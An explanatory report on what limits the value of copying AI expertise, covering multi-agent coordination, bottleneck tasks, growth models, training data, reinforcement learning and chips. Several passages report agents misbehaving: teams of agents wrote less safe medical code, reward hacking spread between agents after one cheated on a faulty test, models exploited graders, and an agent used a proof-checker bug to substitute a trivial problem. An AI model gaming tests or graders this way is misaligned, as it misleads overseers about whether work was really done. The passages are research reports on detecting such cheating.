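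Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. This restored safety on the sepsis task to roughly the single-agent level with every model, but one model improved only partly on the recommender task.

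These results don't show that teams get less done. Because the goals conflicted, programs that missed more sepsis cases also cost less to use. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of 12 tasks, found that teams met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical specifications less well. An employer who counts only finished tasks would see a gain and could miss the harm.

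### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents share work, a shortcut found by one can spread to the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and an honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

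In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the record still showed agents code that passed the test, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat there, nearly always one marked as rejected.

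Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also greatly reduced cheating when the system had not accepted the cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and two after two warnings. The results show that an agent's chance of failing can depend heavily on its teammates, which a test of single agents would miss. They don't measure how often cheating arises in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every problem had a faulty test.

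### Whether faster communication removes coordination costs

Large human teams have always struggled with coordination. Mieczkowski and colleagues quote the software engineer Fred Brooks: "Adding manpower to a late software project, makes it later." Existing members have to spend time training new ones, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team. A team of n has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand.

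A new copy doesn't need to be trained, because it can start with another instance's weights and records. Trammell therefore expects that replacing people with AI will bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

Agents still use tokens to read each other's messages, however fast the messages travel. If each of 100 agents writes a 500-token update every hour and all of them read every update, they read five million tokens an hour, which costs $40 at Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million. With 1,000 agents, the reading grows a hundredfold, to 500 million tokens and $4,000 an hour, and each agent's share would fill half of a one-million-token context every hour. Human organisations deal with this problem through managers and written records. Martin and colleagues did the same, with one lead, 999 helpers and a shared database where agents could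 look up what they needed.

Other coordination problems have little to do with the speed of communication. Every agent can learn from a group chat that the sepsis program is unsafe without any of them becoming responsible for fixing it. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, the instances became more alike by reading one another's answers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat one another as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

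Trammell calls the means of dividing, coordinating and combining work "parallelization technology", and argues that how fast it improves could determine how much a growing population of AI researchers achieves. Extra copies remain useful if the technology improves as fast as the researchers' effective number grows. If it lags, progress accelerates more slowly or stops accelerating, though research still continues faster than before. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring the group size at which additional agents begin mostly to repeat one another's work.

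## Tasks and inputs that extra copies cannot replace

A hospital can run a thousand AI instances to read scans, but its scanners limit how many patients it can examine. With two scanners and 20-minute examinations, it can examine six patients an hour, and instances beyond those needed to read six scans an hour add nothing. Scanning is a bottleneck task, meaning that it limits total output however much the hospital has of everything else. The third premise, that more copies produce more useful work, fails at a bottleneck unless AI can do that task too.

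### How easily one input replaces another

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. For machines and workers, σ is the percentage by which firms increase the number of machines per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of machines. When σ is near zero, firms need the two inputs in nearly fixed proportions, as with scanners and the people who operate them. When σ is high, firms can use more of one and less of the other with little loss of output.

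A standard formula gives the output Y of two equally important inputs, X and Z:

Y = (½ X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ Z^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 this becomes the smaller of the two inputs, and at σ = 1 it becomes the square root of their product. Let X be AI work and Z an input that copies can't supply, such as scanner time. Both start at 1, and Z stays at 1.

| σ | Output with 100 times the AI work | Output with 10,000 times the AI work |
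|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

If σ is below 1, output stays under a fixed limit however much AI work is added. If σ is 1 or above, output can grow without limit, though more slowly than the AI work.

### Restrepo's model of an economy that runs on compute

The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, argues that bottlenecks will not hold back growth in the long run, because AI will eventually do all the bottleneck work. He starts from a simple equation for each kind of work:

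X = L + Q/k

Here X is the amount of work done, L the human labour, Q the compute assigned to the work, and k the compute needed to do one unit of a person's work. If no amount of compute can do the work, k is infinite.

His definition of a bottleneck is slightly wider than the one above. It also covers work whose value would rise without limit if its quantity stayed fixed while the economy grew, as happens to the scarce input at σ = 1. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. He calls all other work supplementary. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of such work, which might include hospitality, crafts and customer support.

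Restrepo assumes that developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that the economy's total compute grows without bound. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with compute, which means every k is finite.

An invented example shows why these premises are enough. Suppose that each unit of a product needs one unit of design and one of assembly. AI can do a unit of design with 1 unit of compute and a unit of assembly with 10. A hundred people can each assemble one product, and nobody else can do either job. With 100 units of compute, AI designs 100 products and the people assemble them. With 1,200 units, designing alone would leave 1,100 designs that nobody could assemble. It is better to spend 200 units on designing 200 products and the other 1,000 on assembling the 100 that people can't get to. From 100 units of compute upwards, output is

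Y = (Q + 1,000) / 11

The 1,000 is the compute that the hundred people save by assembling products themselves. Output is 1,000 products with 10,000 units of compute and 11,000 products with 120,000 units. The people account for about 91 products in both cases.

Restrepo proves that once AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work, compute and labour add to each other instead of multiplying, and output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. People can still earn wages, but never more than the cost of the compute that would replace them.

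He then lets AI do scientific research as well, which raises the growth rate of output to

g_Q × (1 + 1/β)

where g_Q is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 2, output grows by 30% a year. That is far faster than any economy grows today, but it doesn't accelerate unless compute does.

Both premises concern the long run. Restrepo expects that, until compute is plentiful, firms will leave people some work that AI could do, because the same chips are more valuable for other work. A model that could replace every accountant might therefore replace only some of them for years. How soon this changes depends mainly on the supply of chips.

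### Physical work and the first premise

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) disputes Restrepo's assumption that AI systems will be able to control whatever machines physical work requires. Moravec's paradox is the observation that movement and perception, which people find easy, are often much harder for computers than mathematics or logic. Bara lets k be infinite for at least one essential physical task. If physical and mental work combine with σ = 1, people who do that task keep a fixed share of the economy's income however much compute there is. Output still grows with compute, but less than proportionally.

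Bara also gives a numerical example with a finite k, in which AI takes over mental work after about 11.5 years but physical work only after 92. The long delay comes from an error in units. The example assumes 10^22 FLOP of AI computing a year worldwide, which is roughly what the world's AI chips could do in a second. OpenAI's chips alone did about 10^25 FLOP a day in 2025. With the correct units and everything else unchanged, AI could take over the physical work after about six years.

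The objection therefore depends on k being infinite, which Bara assumes without showing. A finite amount of computing could probably guide a robot hand that works as well as a human one. A more serious difficulty is that physical work requires a body, and a million instances of a model that understands plumbing cannot fix a leak without one. Restrepo allows for inputs other than computing by treating Q, where necessary, as a bundle of computing and energy. But the bundle would also have to include robots and instruments. Growth in the supply of chips would then not be enough to satisfy his second premise, because factories would have to expand the supply of robots at a similar rate.

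Some work may also need a person because the customer wants one. Restrepo argues that enough computing can make up for the missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. His argument is plausible for a patient who mainly wants to get better, but less so for an audience that pays to see a human pianist. Such work matters little to growth if it is supplementary, as Restrepo suggests live performance is.

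### The ceiling when AI can do only part of the work

Until AI can do every kind of bottleneck work, the remaining human tasks limit output. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates this limit for AI research. In his model, research consists of many tasks that all contribute to the result, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1. AI can do a share α of them, and L human researchers do the rest. However many instances there are, research capacity can't exceed

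L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Suppose σ = 0.5 and AI can do half of the tasks. The researchers can then put twice as much labour into each remaining task, which doubles research capacity. AI labour is so plentiful that the tasks it does no longer limit output, which doubles capacity again. The ceiling is four times what the researchers could do alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, each of these two gains is tenfold, and the ceiling is 100 times human capacity.

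A developer needs unlimited AI labour to reach the ceiling. The next table uses Tadepalli's formula with σ = 0.5 to show research capacity with smaller amounts, as a multiple of what the researchers could do alone:

| AI labour, as a multiple of human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 |

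Increasing AI labour from ten times to 1,000 times human labour raises capacity by only a tenth if AI can do half of the tasks, but more than eightfold if it can do 90% of them. A better model is therefore worth much more than extra copies at first, and copies become valuable once the model can do nearly all the tasks.

The ceiling depends heavily on σ, which nobody knows well. Tadepalli uses a baseline of 0.61, from an Epoch AI model of the economy, and considers values from 0 to 0.83. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is ten times human capacity at σ = 0, about 370 times at 0.61 and about 760,000 times at 0.83. Even a low ceiling may allow a large gain. If AI could never do 5% of tasks, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be 400 times human capacity.

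Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates how fast α is growing from METR's time horizon. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the remaining work. If AI could do half of the tasks, one doubling would take it to about 80% and a second to about 92%. With σ = 0.5, each doubling would raise the ceiling roughly sixfold.

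This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the Remote Labor Index showed that length isn't the only thing that makes a task hard for AI. If some short tasks are hard to automate, a longer time horizon raises the ceiling less than Tadepalli calculates.

In Tadepalli's model, AI progress can keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers only if the ceiling and the supply of AI labour both rise fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of new discoveries. Both did so in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this figure is not a probability. In 80% of the simulations, the supply of AI labour was the tighter constraint, since with fixed hardware it can grow only as fast as software becomes more efficient. The model also leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments, which could limit progress even if AI did all the thinking.

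### Work that takes a fixed amount of time

Some experiments take time that no amount of computing can shorten. Bacteria divide, crops ripen and concrete hardens at rates set by biology and chemistry. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, even if AI can plan it quickly and analyse the results on the day they arrive.

Suppose a laboratory improves an enzyme in 12 rounds, each with one week of planning and analysis and three weeks of growing and testing samples. The project takes 48 weeks. If AI reduces the planning and analysis to an hour per round, the project still takes just over 36 weeks, a saving of about a quarter. Running a thousand more instances of the AI wouldn't shorten it further.

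Better planning could save far more time by reducing the number of rounds. If AI chose samples so well that six rounds were enough, the project would take 18 weeks. The laboratory could also test four times as many samples in each round, but it would need more equipment, materials, and technicians or robots.

The value of extra copies to a laboratory therefore depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. In fields with precise theories, such as lens design, engineers can simulate thousands of versions and build only the best. Where theory is weak, as it is for many drug side effects, thinking alone cannot show what will happen in patients.

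### Whether research labour can replace computing experiments

The same problem is easier to measure in AI research, because experiments run on chips and companies buy both chips and labour. METR notes that experiments make up a substantial share of the cost of research on leading models. If good thinking can replace many of these experiments, a developer with a fixed number of chips could still benefit from a large increase in AI researchers. Otherwise, most of the new researchers would spend their time waiting for results.

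*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the paper measures how much more of it the companies used per employee in response.

Their two models gave opposite answers. The first measures research compute in FLOP and gives σ = 2.58, which means that labour and compute readily replace each other. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are needed in fixed proportion.

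The models disagree because the cost of a FLOP fell while the cost of a large experiment rose. If a FLOP becomes ten times cheaper but the newest model takes 100 times as many FLOP to train, testing an idea at full scale costs ten times as much. Companies responded to cheaper FLOP by buying far more of them per employee, which looks like substituting compute for labour. But they also kept paying for large experiments as these became more expensive, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without them.

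Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second model badly wrong. The first model is also fragile, because another way of calculating compute prices lowered its estimate to 0.89, just inside the range that implies a ceiling.

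The disagreement is about whether researchers can use small experiments to predict results in large models. If an idea that works in a small model nearly always works in one a thousand times larger, researchers can test a thousand ideas with the computing power needed for one full-scale trial. More capable researchers, human or AI, might also predict these results more accurately. Whitfill and Wu hold this skill constant, so the second model may overstate how much a fixed number of chips would constrain very capable AI researchers.

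### OpenAI's accounts of its own research

OpenAI has published two accounts of how agents affect its research, which show how fast AI labour can grow and where it runs into limits. In September 2026, it reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Its agents worked fewer total hours than its people until June, but about three times as many by August.

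OpenAI published a second account in November. By then the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), and researchers at the 90th percentile were using $23,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds a similar rate of growth. No company could expand its human research staff that quickly. But these figures are based on list prices, and part of the rise comes from researchers switching to more expensive models.

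Agents are also completing more tasks without help. EconoTimes gives OpenAI's estimates by the time a person would need:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase does not measure ability alone.

Success varies even more by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. If a project needed ten hours of each, and a person had to do whatever the agents failed at, she would have 2.1 hours of monitoring and 7.5 hours of coding left. The agents would have roughly halved her work, but nearly four-fifths of the remainder would be coding,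 which they do badly. Running more copies would do little to reduce those 7.5 hours.

OpenAI expects the same pattern across its research, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' time and becoming the important bottlenecks. In August, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text its agents wrote, and people set the research priorities. But agents have relieved at least one old bottleneck. They have become so good at fixing problems with OpenAI's research systems that one team has stopped holding its help sessions for researchers who run into them.

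Chips appear to be another constraint. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its most capable model, for security reasons. Over the following week, computing for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers quickly used the chips for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. They evidently had more experiments worth running than their chips could handle.

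For the November account, OpenAI also asked its researchers how much they would sacrifice to keep the agents. According to EconoTimes, the median answer was 30% when the sacrifice was the team's compute and 40% when it was colleagues. If the answers are accurate, losing 30% of the compute would hurt about as much as losing 40% of the people. The choice was hypothetical, and researchers may misjudge how much agents help them.

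None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that progress would accelerate even without more people or chips if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper puts the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. That figure has been rising, so the threshold may not be far off, but the effect could also weaken if human judgement, computing or data became scarce.

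### More code and fewer finished products

Speeding up one task also tends to have a smaller effect on the finished product than on the task itself. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise by a corresponding amount.

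Amdahl's law can account for a gap of this size. If coding made up 36% of the work behind a release, doing it 2.8 times as fast would raise the number of releases by 30%. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. Alternatively, some of the additional code may have had little value. Either way, estimating AI's contribution from the amount of code would greatly overstate it. The download figures suggest a further limit, since people don't gain time to try new software when companies produce more of it.

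### How quickly organisations can change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

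Organisations could slow the adoption of AI expertise. Before an insurance company could rely on a model that assessed claims as well as its staff, it would have to connect the model to old databases, decide who is responsible for its mistakes, satisfy regulators, and find other work for the staff or dismiss them. This may take years, and a thousand more instances would not make the regulator decide sooner. During those years, the supply of AI expertise could grow enormously while the company used hardly any of it.

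The best answer to this argument is that new companies can grow without waiting for old ones to change. An insurer that starts with AI assessors has no old databases to connect and no staff to retrain. If its costs are much lower, it can take customers from established companies or force them to adapt. AI can also do part of the reorganising, for example by moving records into a new system. A company can often start using AI through the computers it already has, whereas factory owners had to redesign their buildings when electric motors replaced steam engines.

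Some evidence suggests that later adopters can move quickly. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the company's legal, finance and recruiting departments began to do most of their AI work through its coding agent, Codex, around April 2026. They started later than other departments but made the change much faster. However, OpenAI is not a typical employer, because it builds the agent and its staff have strong reasons to use it. The figures also measure how much text the agents write, which may grow much faster than the work they complete.

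New companies can avoid old habits but still have to follow the law. An AI-run clinic would need licensed physicians wherever the law requires them, and a new drug company would have to run clinical trials. Organisations are therefore likely to slow AI most in medicine, law and other professions where somebody outside the company has to approve the work. The delay could be much shorter in software, translation and research, where a small new company can sell its output directly.

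## The data from which expertise is learned

Copying a model requires no new data, but teaching it to do new work requires examples of that work or a way of telling good attempts from bad ones. A shortage of data would therefore slow the expansion of AI expertise into new kinds of work, but it wouldn't make existing expertise harder to copy.

Developers train models on three kinds of data. General text, mostly from the web, gives a model its language and broad knowledge. Human experts demonstrate tasks and grade models' attempts at them. Models also generate their own data by practising on tasks whose results a computer can check. Text is cheap but limited in supply, experts' time is expensive, and practice uses mostly compute.

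### The stock of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much public text people have written and when developers will have used all of it. It puts Google's index at 250 billion web pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, the estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

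Much of this text is repetitive or poor, and Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use only 10% to 40% of it without harming the model. But they thought that training a model on the same text repeatedly could be worth as much as having up to five times more text. With both adjustments, the effective stock was about 300 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

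The largest training datasets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years, which agrees with the forecast's median date of 2028 (range 2026 to 2032). New writing could not postpone the date by much, because the paper's forecast was that text on the web would grow by at most 10% a year.

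The forecast period has begun, but leading developers rarely disclose how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell how close developers are to the limit. Models have kept improving, partly because developers rely less on text than they did. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. They still list data among the bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030.

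Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) concluded that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that training data as a whole would not. Images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, although how much a model can learn about law or medicine from video is uncertain. The other source is data that models generate.

Generated data can also increase how much a model learns from existing text. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) trained two models with 8 billion weights each on the same 10 billion tokens of documents, with 40 billion tokens of training per model. One model was trained on the documents four times. The other was trained on them once, with model-written reasoning added to explain them. Both improved at a similar pace at first, but the first model then levelled off while the second kept improving, especially in mathematics. The experiment used about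 a thousandth as much text as is used to train a leading model. The model that wrote the reasoning had presumably also been trained on far more than 10 billion tokens, so part of the gain may have come from transferring its knowledge to the new model.

### How practice replaces text with compute

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them with tasks, and described the process in Epoch AI's newsletter. It has four steps:

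1. The developer gives the model a task, such as repairing a program, and a set of actions it can take, such as editing files and running code.
2. The model attempts the task many times. The attempts differ because its choice of words is partly random.
3. A grader scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the repaired program.
4. The training software adjusts the weights so that the steps in the more successful attempts become more likely.

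Many versions of the method compare attempts at the same task. A simple version adjusts the model according to each attempt's score minus the group's average. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 4 of 64 attempts succeed, the average is about 0.06, so each success counts as +0.94 and each failure as −0.06. If all 64 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

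If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts includes both successes and failures is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts is 73% when p is 2%, but only 6% when p is 0.1%. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% to 3% of the time. This kind of practice is much more effective at strengthening a weak skill than at creating a new one, so the general knowledge that models get from text still matters.

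A small amount of human work can yield a great deal of experience for a model. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, using 500,000 tokens per attempt. That is 32 million tokens per task, which cost $480 at $15 per million. Using the task in five training runs yields 160 million tokens for $2,400. Epoch AI cites a real case, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, for which tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers led to trillions of generated tokens.

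Mechanize sells such tasks, and it uses the calculation to argue that developers should pay more for them. The argument is still plausible, because saving a few hundred dollars on a task's design makes little sense if a bad design wastes $2,400 of compute. More chips can't make up for a lack of good tasks, so in the terms of the previous section, the elasticity of substitution between compute and tasks is low.

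### Training on a model's own output

A developer could also train each model on a large body of text written by the previous one, without tasks or graders. Repeating this tends to make the models worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls this model collapse and reports that it is inevitable when each generation trains only on the output of the one before.

When a model is trained on text written by an earlier model, rare knowledge can disappear by chance. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a particular drug interaction, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand documents to train its successor. There is a 0.999^1000, or 37%, chance that none of them mentions the interaction, in which case the successor never learns about it and can't pass it on. If the interaction does appear, it may be more or less common than before, and the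 next generation adds another random error. Mistakes can also build up, because nothing in the process removes them.

Developers can reduce the problem by adding generated text to the human text instead of replacing it, so that every generation of models still trains on the original documents. This prevents much of the loss but doesn't by itself teach the model anything new.

Filtering a model's answers can add information that the model lacked, namely which of them were right. If a model solves a kind of problem correctly one time in ten and a checker discards the wrong answers, a second model trained only on the correct ones will probably succeed more often than the first. Genewein and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero, a program that searched ahead to find better moves than its first choices, and then trained on the results so that its first choices improved.

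How much filtering generated data helps depends on the checker. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analysed filtering mathematically in linear regression, a simple statistical model, and found that whether retraining improved the model depended on the amount of generated data, how strictly the checker filtered it, and the checker's bias. Bias matters because consistent errors don't cancel out over many examples, as random errors partly do. If a checker always prefers confident answers, for instance, each generation of the model will be more confident than the last, whether or not it is more accurate.

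### Mathematics and clinical judgement

Lean, the program used in the large formalisation projects, is an almost ideal checker for mathematics. A model can attempt the same problem thousands of times and learn each time whether its proof is valid. Lean doesn't need a known proof to compare against, so it can also check proofs of open problems. Genewein and colleagues list a Lean-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers.

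Clinical judgement offers a much weaker signal than mathematical proof, which Lean can check in a single run. A physician may not learn for years whether a treatment worked, and the records are private. She also sees only what happened under the treatment she chose, and the patient might have recovered without it. A single patient's recovery is therefore very weak evidence that the decision was right. If one treatment reduces the risk of death from 10% to 9%, a trial would need about 13,500 patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards.

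Negotiation has similar problems. The other side rarely reveals the worst terms it would have accepted, and nobody can repeat the same negotiation 64 times with a person who has forgotten the earlier attempts. Models can practise on simulated patients and opponents, but they then learn what works in the simulation. If simulated opponents give in to bluffing more easily than people do, the model will learn to bluff too much.

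According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, o1, the first OpenAI model trained heavily in this way, improved most in areas with verifiable answers. Some skills do carry over to other tasks. A later model, o3, became good at working out where a photograph was taken, although SemiAnalysis says OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do this. But that task also has a definite answer. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will accelerate in easily checked work, including much of mathematics and programming, but not equally in the rest of the economy.

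Available tests are also concentrated in these fields. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts an occupation as covered if public benchmarks include at least five questions on one of its tasks. By this measure, benchmarks cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells training data, so it benefits from pointing out gaps, but the count is still informative because developers can use the same kinds of tasks and graders for testing and training.

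### What developers pay human experts

When no program can check a model's work, developers pay people to define good work. 新智元 describes a former content marketer who joined several hundred people on a project run by Mercor. They wrote requests a user might make to a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for judging other answers. Each set took hours to write, and other workers reviewed it. A second AI model can apply such criteria to millions of attempts by the model being trained, so a few hours of an expert's judgement can guide a large amount of training.

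Developers have spent billions of dollars on this work, according to 新智元. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $1.5 billion a year, but only about $133 per contractor per day, so many probably work part-time. At the pay and hours reported earlier for US physicians, the same money would employ at most about 4,500 physicians.

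Pay for experts who train AI models varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys. This is near the top of the market. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks advertisements on many platforms, found on 4 December 2026 that the typical advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another.

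Developers buy tasks for reinforcement learning, which Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly priced at $200 to $2,000 each, with a few complex software engineering tasks costing up to $20,000. Developers also buy imitation websites and programs for models to practise on. SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack.

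Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such tasks and practice environments over a year, according to a September 2025 press report that Barber and Denain cite. If all of it went on tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, it would buy 500,000 to 5 million of them. Barber and Denain also give a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. These figures suggest that compute still costs far more than human teaching, although they are for different companies, and Cunningham and colleagues note that hardly any estimates exist of what AI developers spend on data overall.

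### Whether AI will keep needing human experts

Running more copies of an AI doesn't require more human teachers. If a developer pays lawyers $400 an hour for 1,000 hours of grading, the cost is $400,000, or 40 cents per copy if a million copies use the result. This spending is part of F, the shared training cost in Hanson's formula.

Developers need new expert work each time they want a better model. Barber and Denain report that once a model solves a task about 70% of the time, developers may discard it and look for a harder one. As models improve, fewer people can write tasks that are still difficult for them or find the errors in their answers. Laws and treatments also change, so someone has to update the criteria.

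For now, supervising experts appears to be harder than finding them. Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks, and one asked how a company can be sure its contractors aren't using language models. If they are, the developer is paying expert rates for a model's output, and training on that output unfiltered carries the risks described above.

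People become experts partly by doing simpler work first. If AI takes over the work of junior lawyers, there may eventually be fewer senior lawyers who can judge a difficult brief. This would matter little if AI could reliably grade expert work by then, but it can't yet do so in general. The Center for AI Safety, for example, found that its automated judge was too lenient.

### Friction or barrier

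Genewein and colleagues argue that the data wall, the point at which developers run out of suitable data, may be "a friction but not a fundamental blocker". Developers can use compute to run simulations, to let agents practise and to improve on a model's first answers, so the supply of data can grow with the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that, according to one line of research, most advances in AI algorithms make better use of the same data.

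All of these methods need a reliable way to recognise good work. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of one the evaluation problem and see a serious possibility that it will slow progress. They expect the problem to get worse when models exceed human ability, because people can no longer supply correct answers for comparison or judge the work quickly enough.

A model under strong pressure to score well will also find faults in the grader to exploit. Barber and Denain give the example of a model that is asked to fix a program but instead looks up a later version that somebody has already fixed. Even proof checkers can have faults. In a simulated mathematics conference described by Genewein and colleagues, one agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott.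 Genewein and colleagues take this as a sign that AI could help watch for such behaviour.

The evaluation problem is less serious when AI supplies existing kinds of expertise than when it creates new ones. To expand the supply of competent tax advice, a model only has to match good tax advisers, and there are enough of them to write tasks and judge its answers. Relying on their help may delay AI in a profession by months or years, but once a model has learned the work, its developer can copy it without asking them again.

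Learning from existing text may not be enough to develop expertise that nobody has yet. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. On this view, models also need to form new concepts from observation and test them against the physical world. Mathematics is largely an exception, because a computer can check a proof that no person has thought of. But if a model recommends a treatment that no physician would choose, only a trial can show whether the recommendation is right.

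## Chips and memory as the limit on running copies

The fourth premise is that the physical inputs of AI can grow faster than the expert workforce. Chips are the most immediate of these inputs. The number of instances a chip can serve depends on how fast it does arithmetic and fetches data from memory. Both processors and memory are in short supply in late 2026, and a new factory for either takes about two years to build. Even so, the world's capacity to run models has been more than tripling each year.

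### Reading a request and writing the answer

A chip handles a request in two stages: it reads the input, then writes the answer. All the input tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them in parallel, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast it reads. For each token, the chip stores intermediate results, known as the KV cache, which the model uses to write the answer.

Writing is slower because the model must finish each token before it can start the next. For every token, the chip fetches weights and the request's KV cache from memory, then does only a little arithmetic with them. If the chip wrote one answer at a time, its arithmetic circuits would be idle most of the time. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that deliver data much faster than the memory in an ordinary computer.

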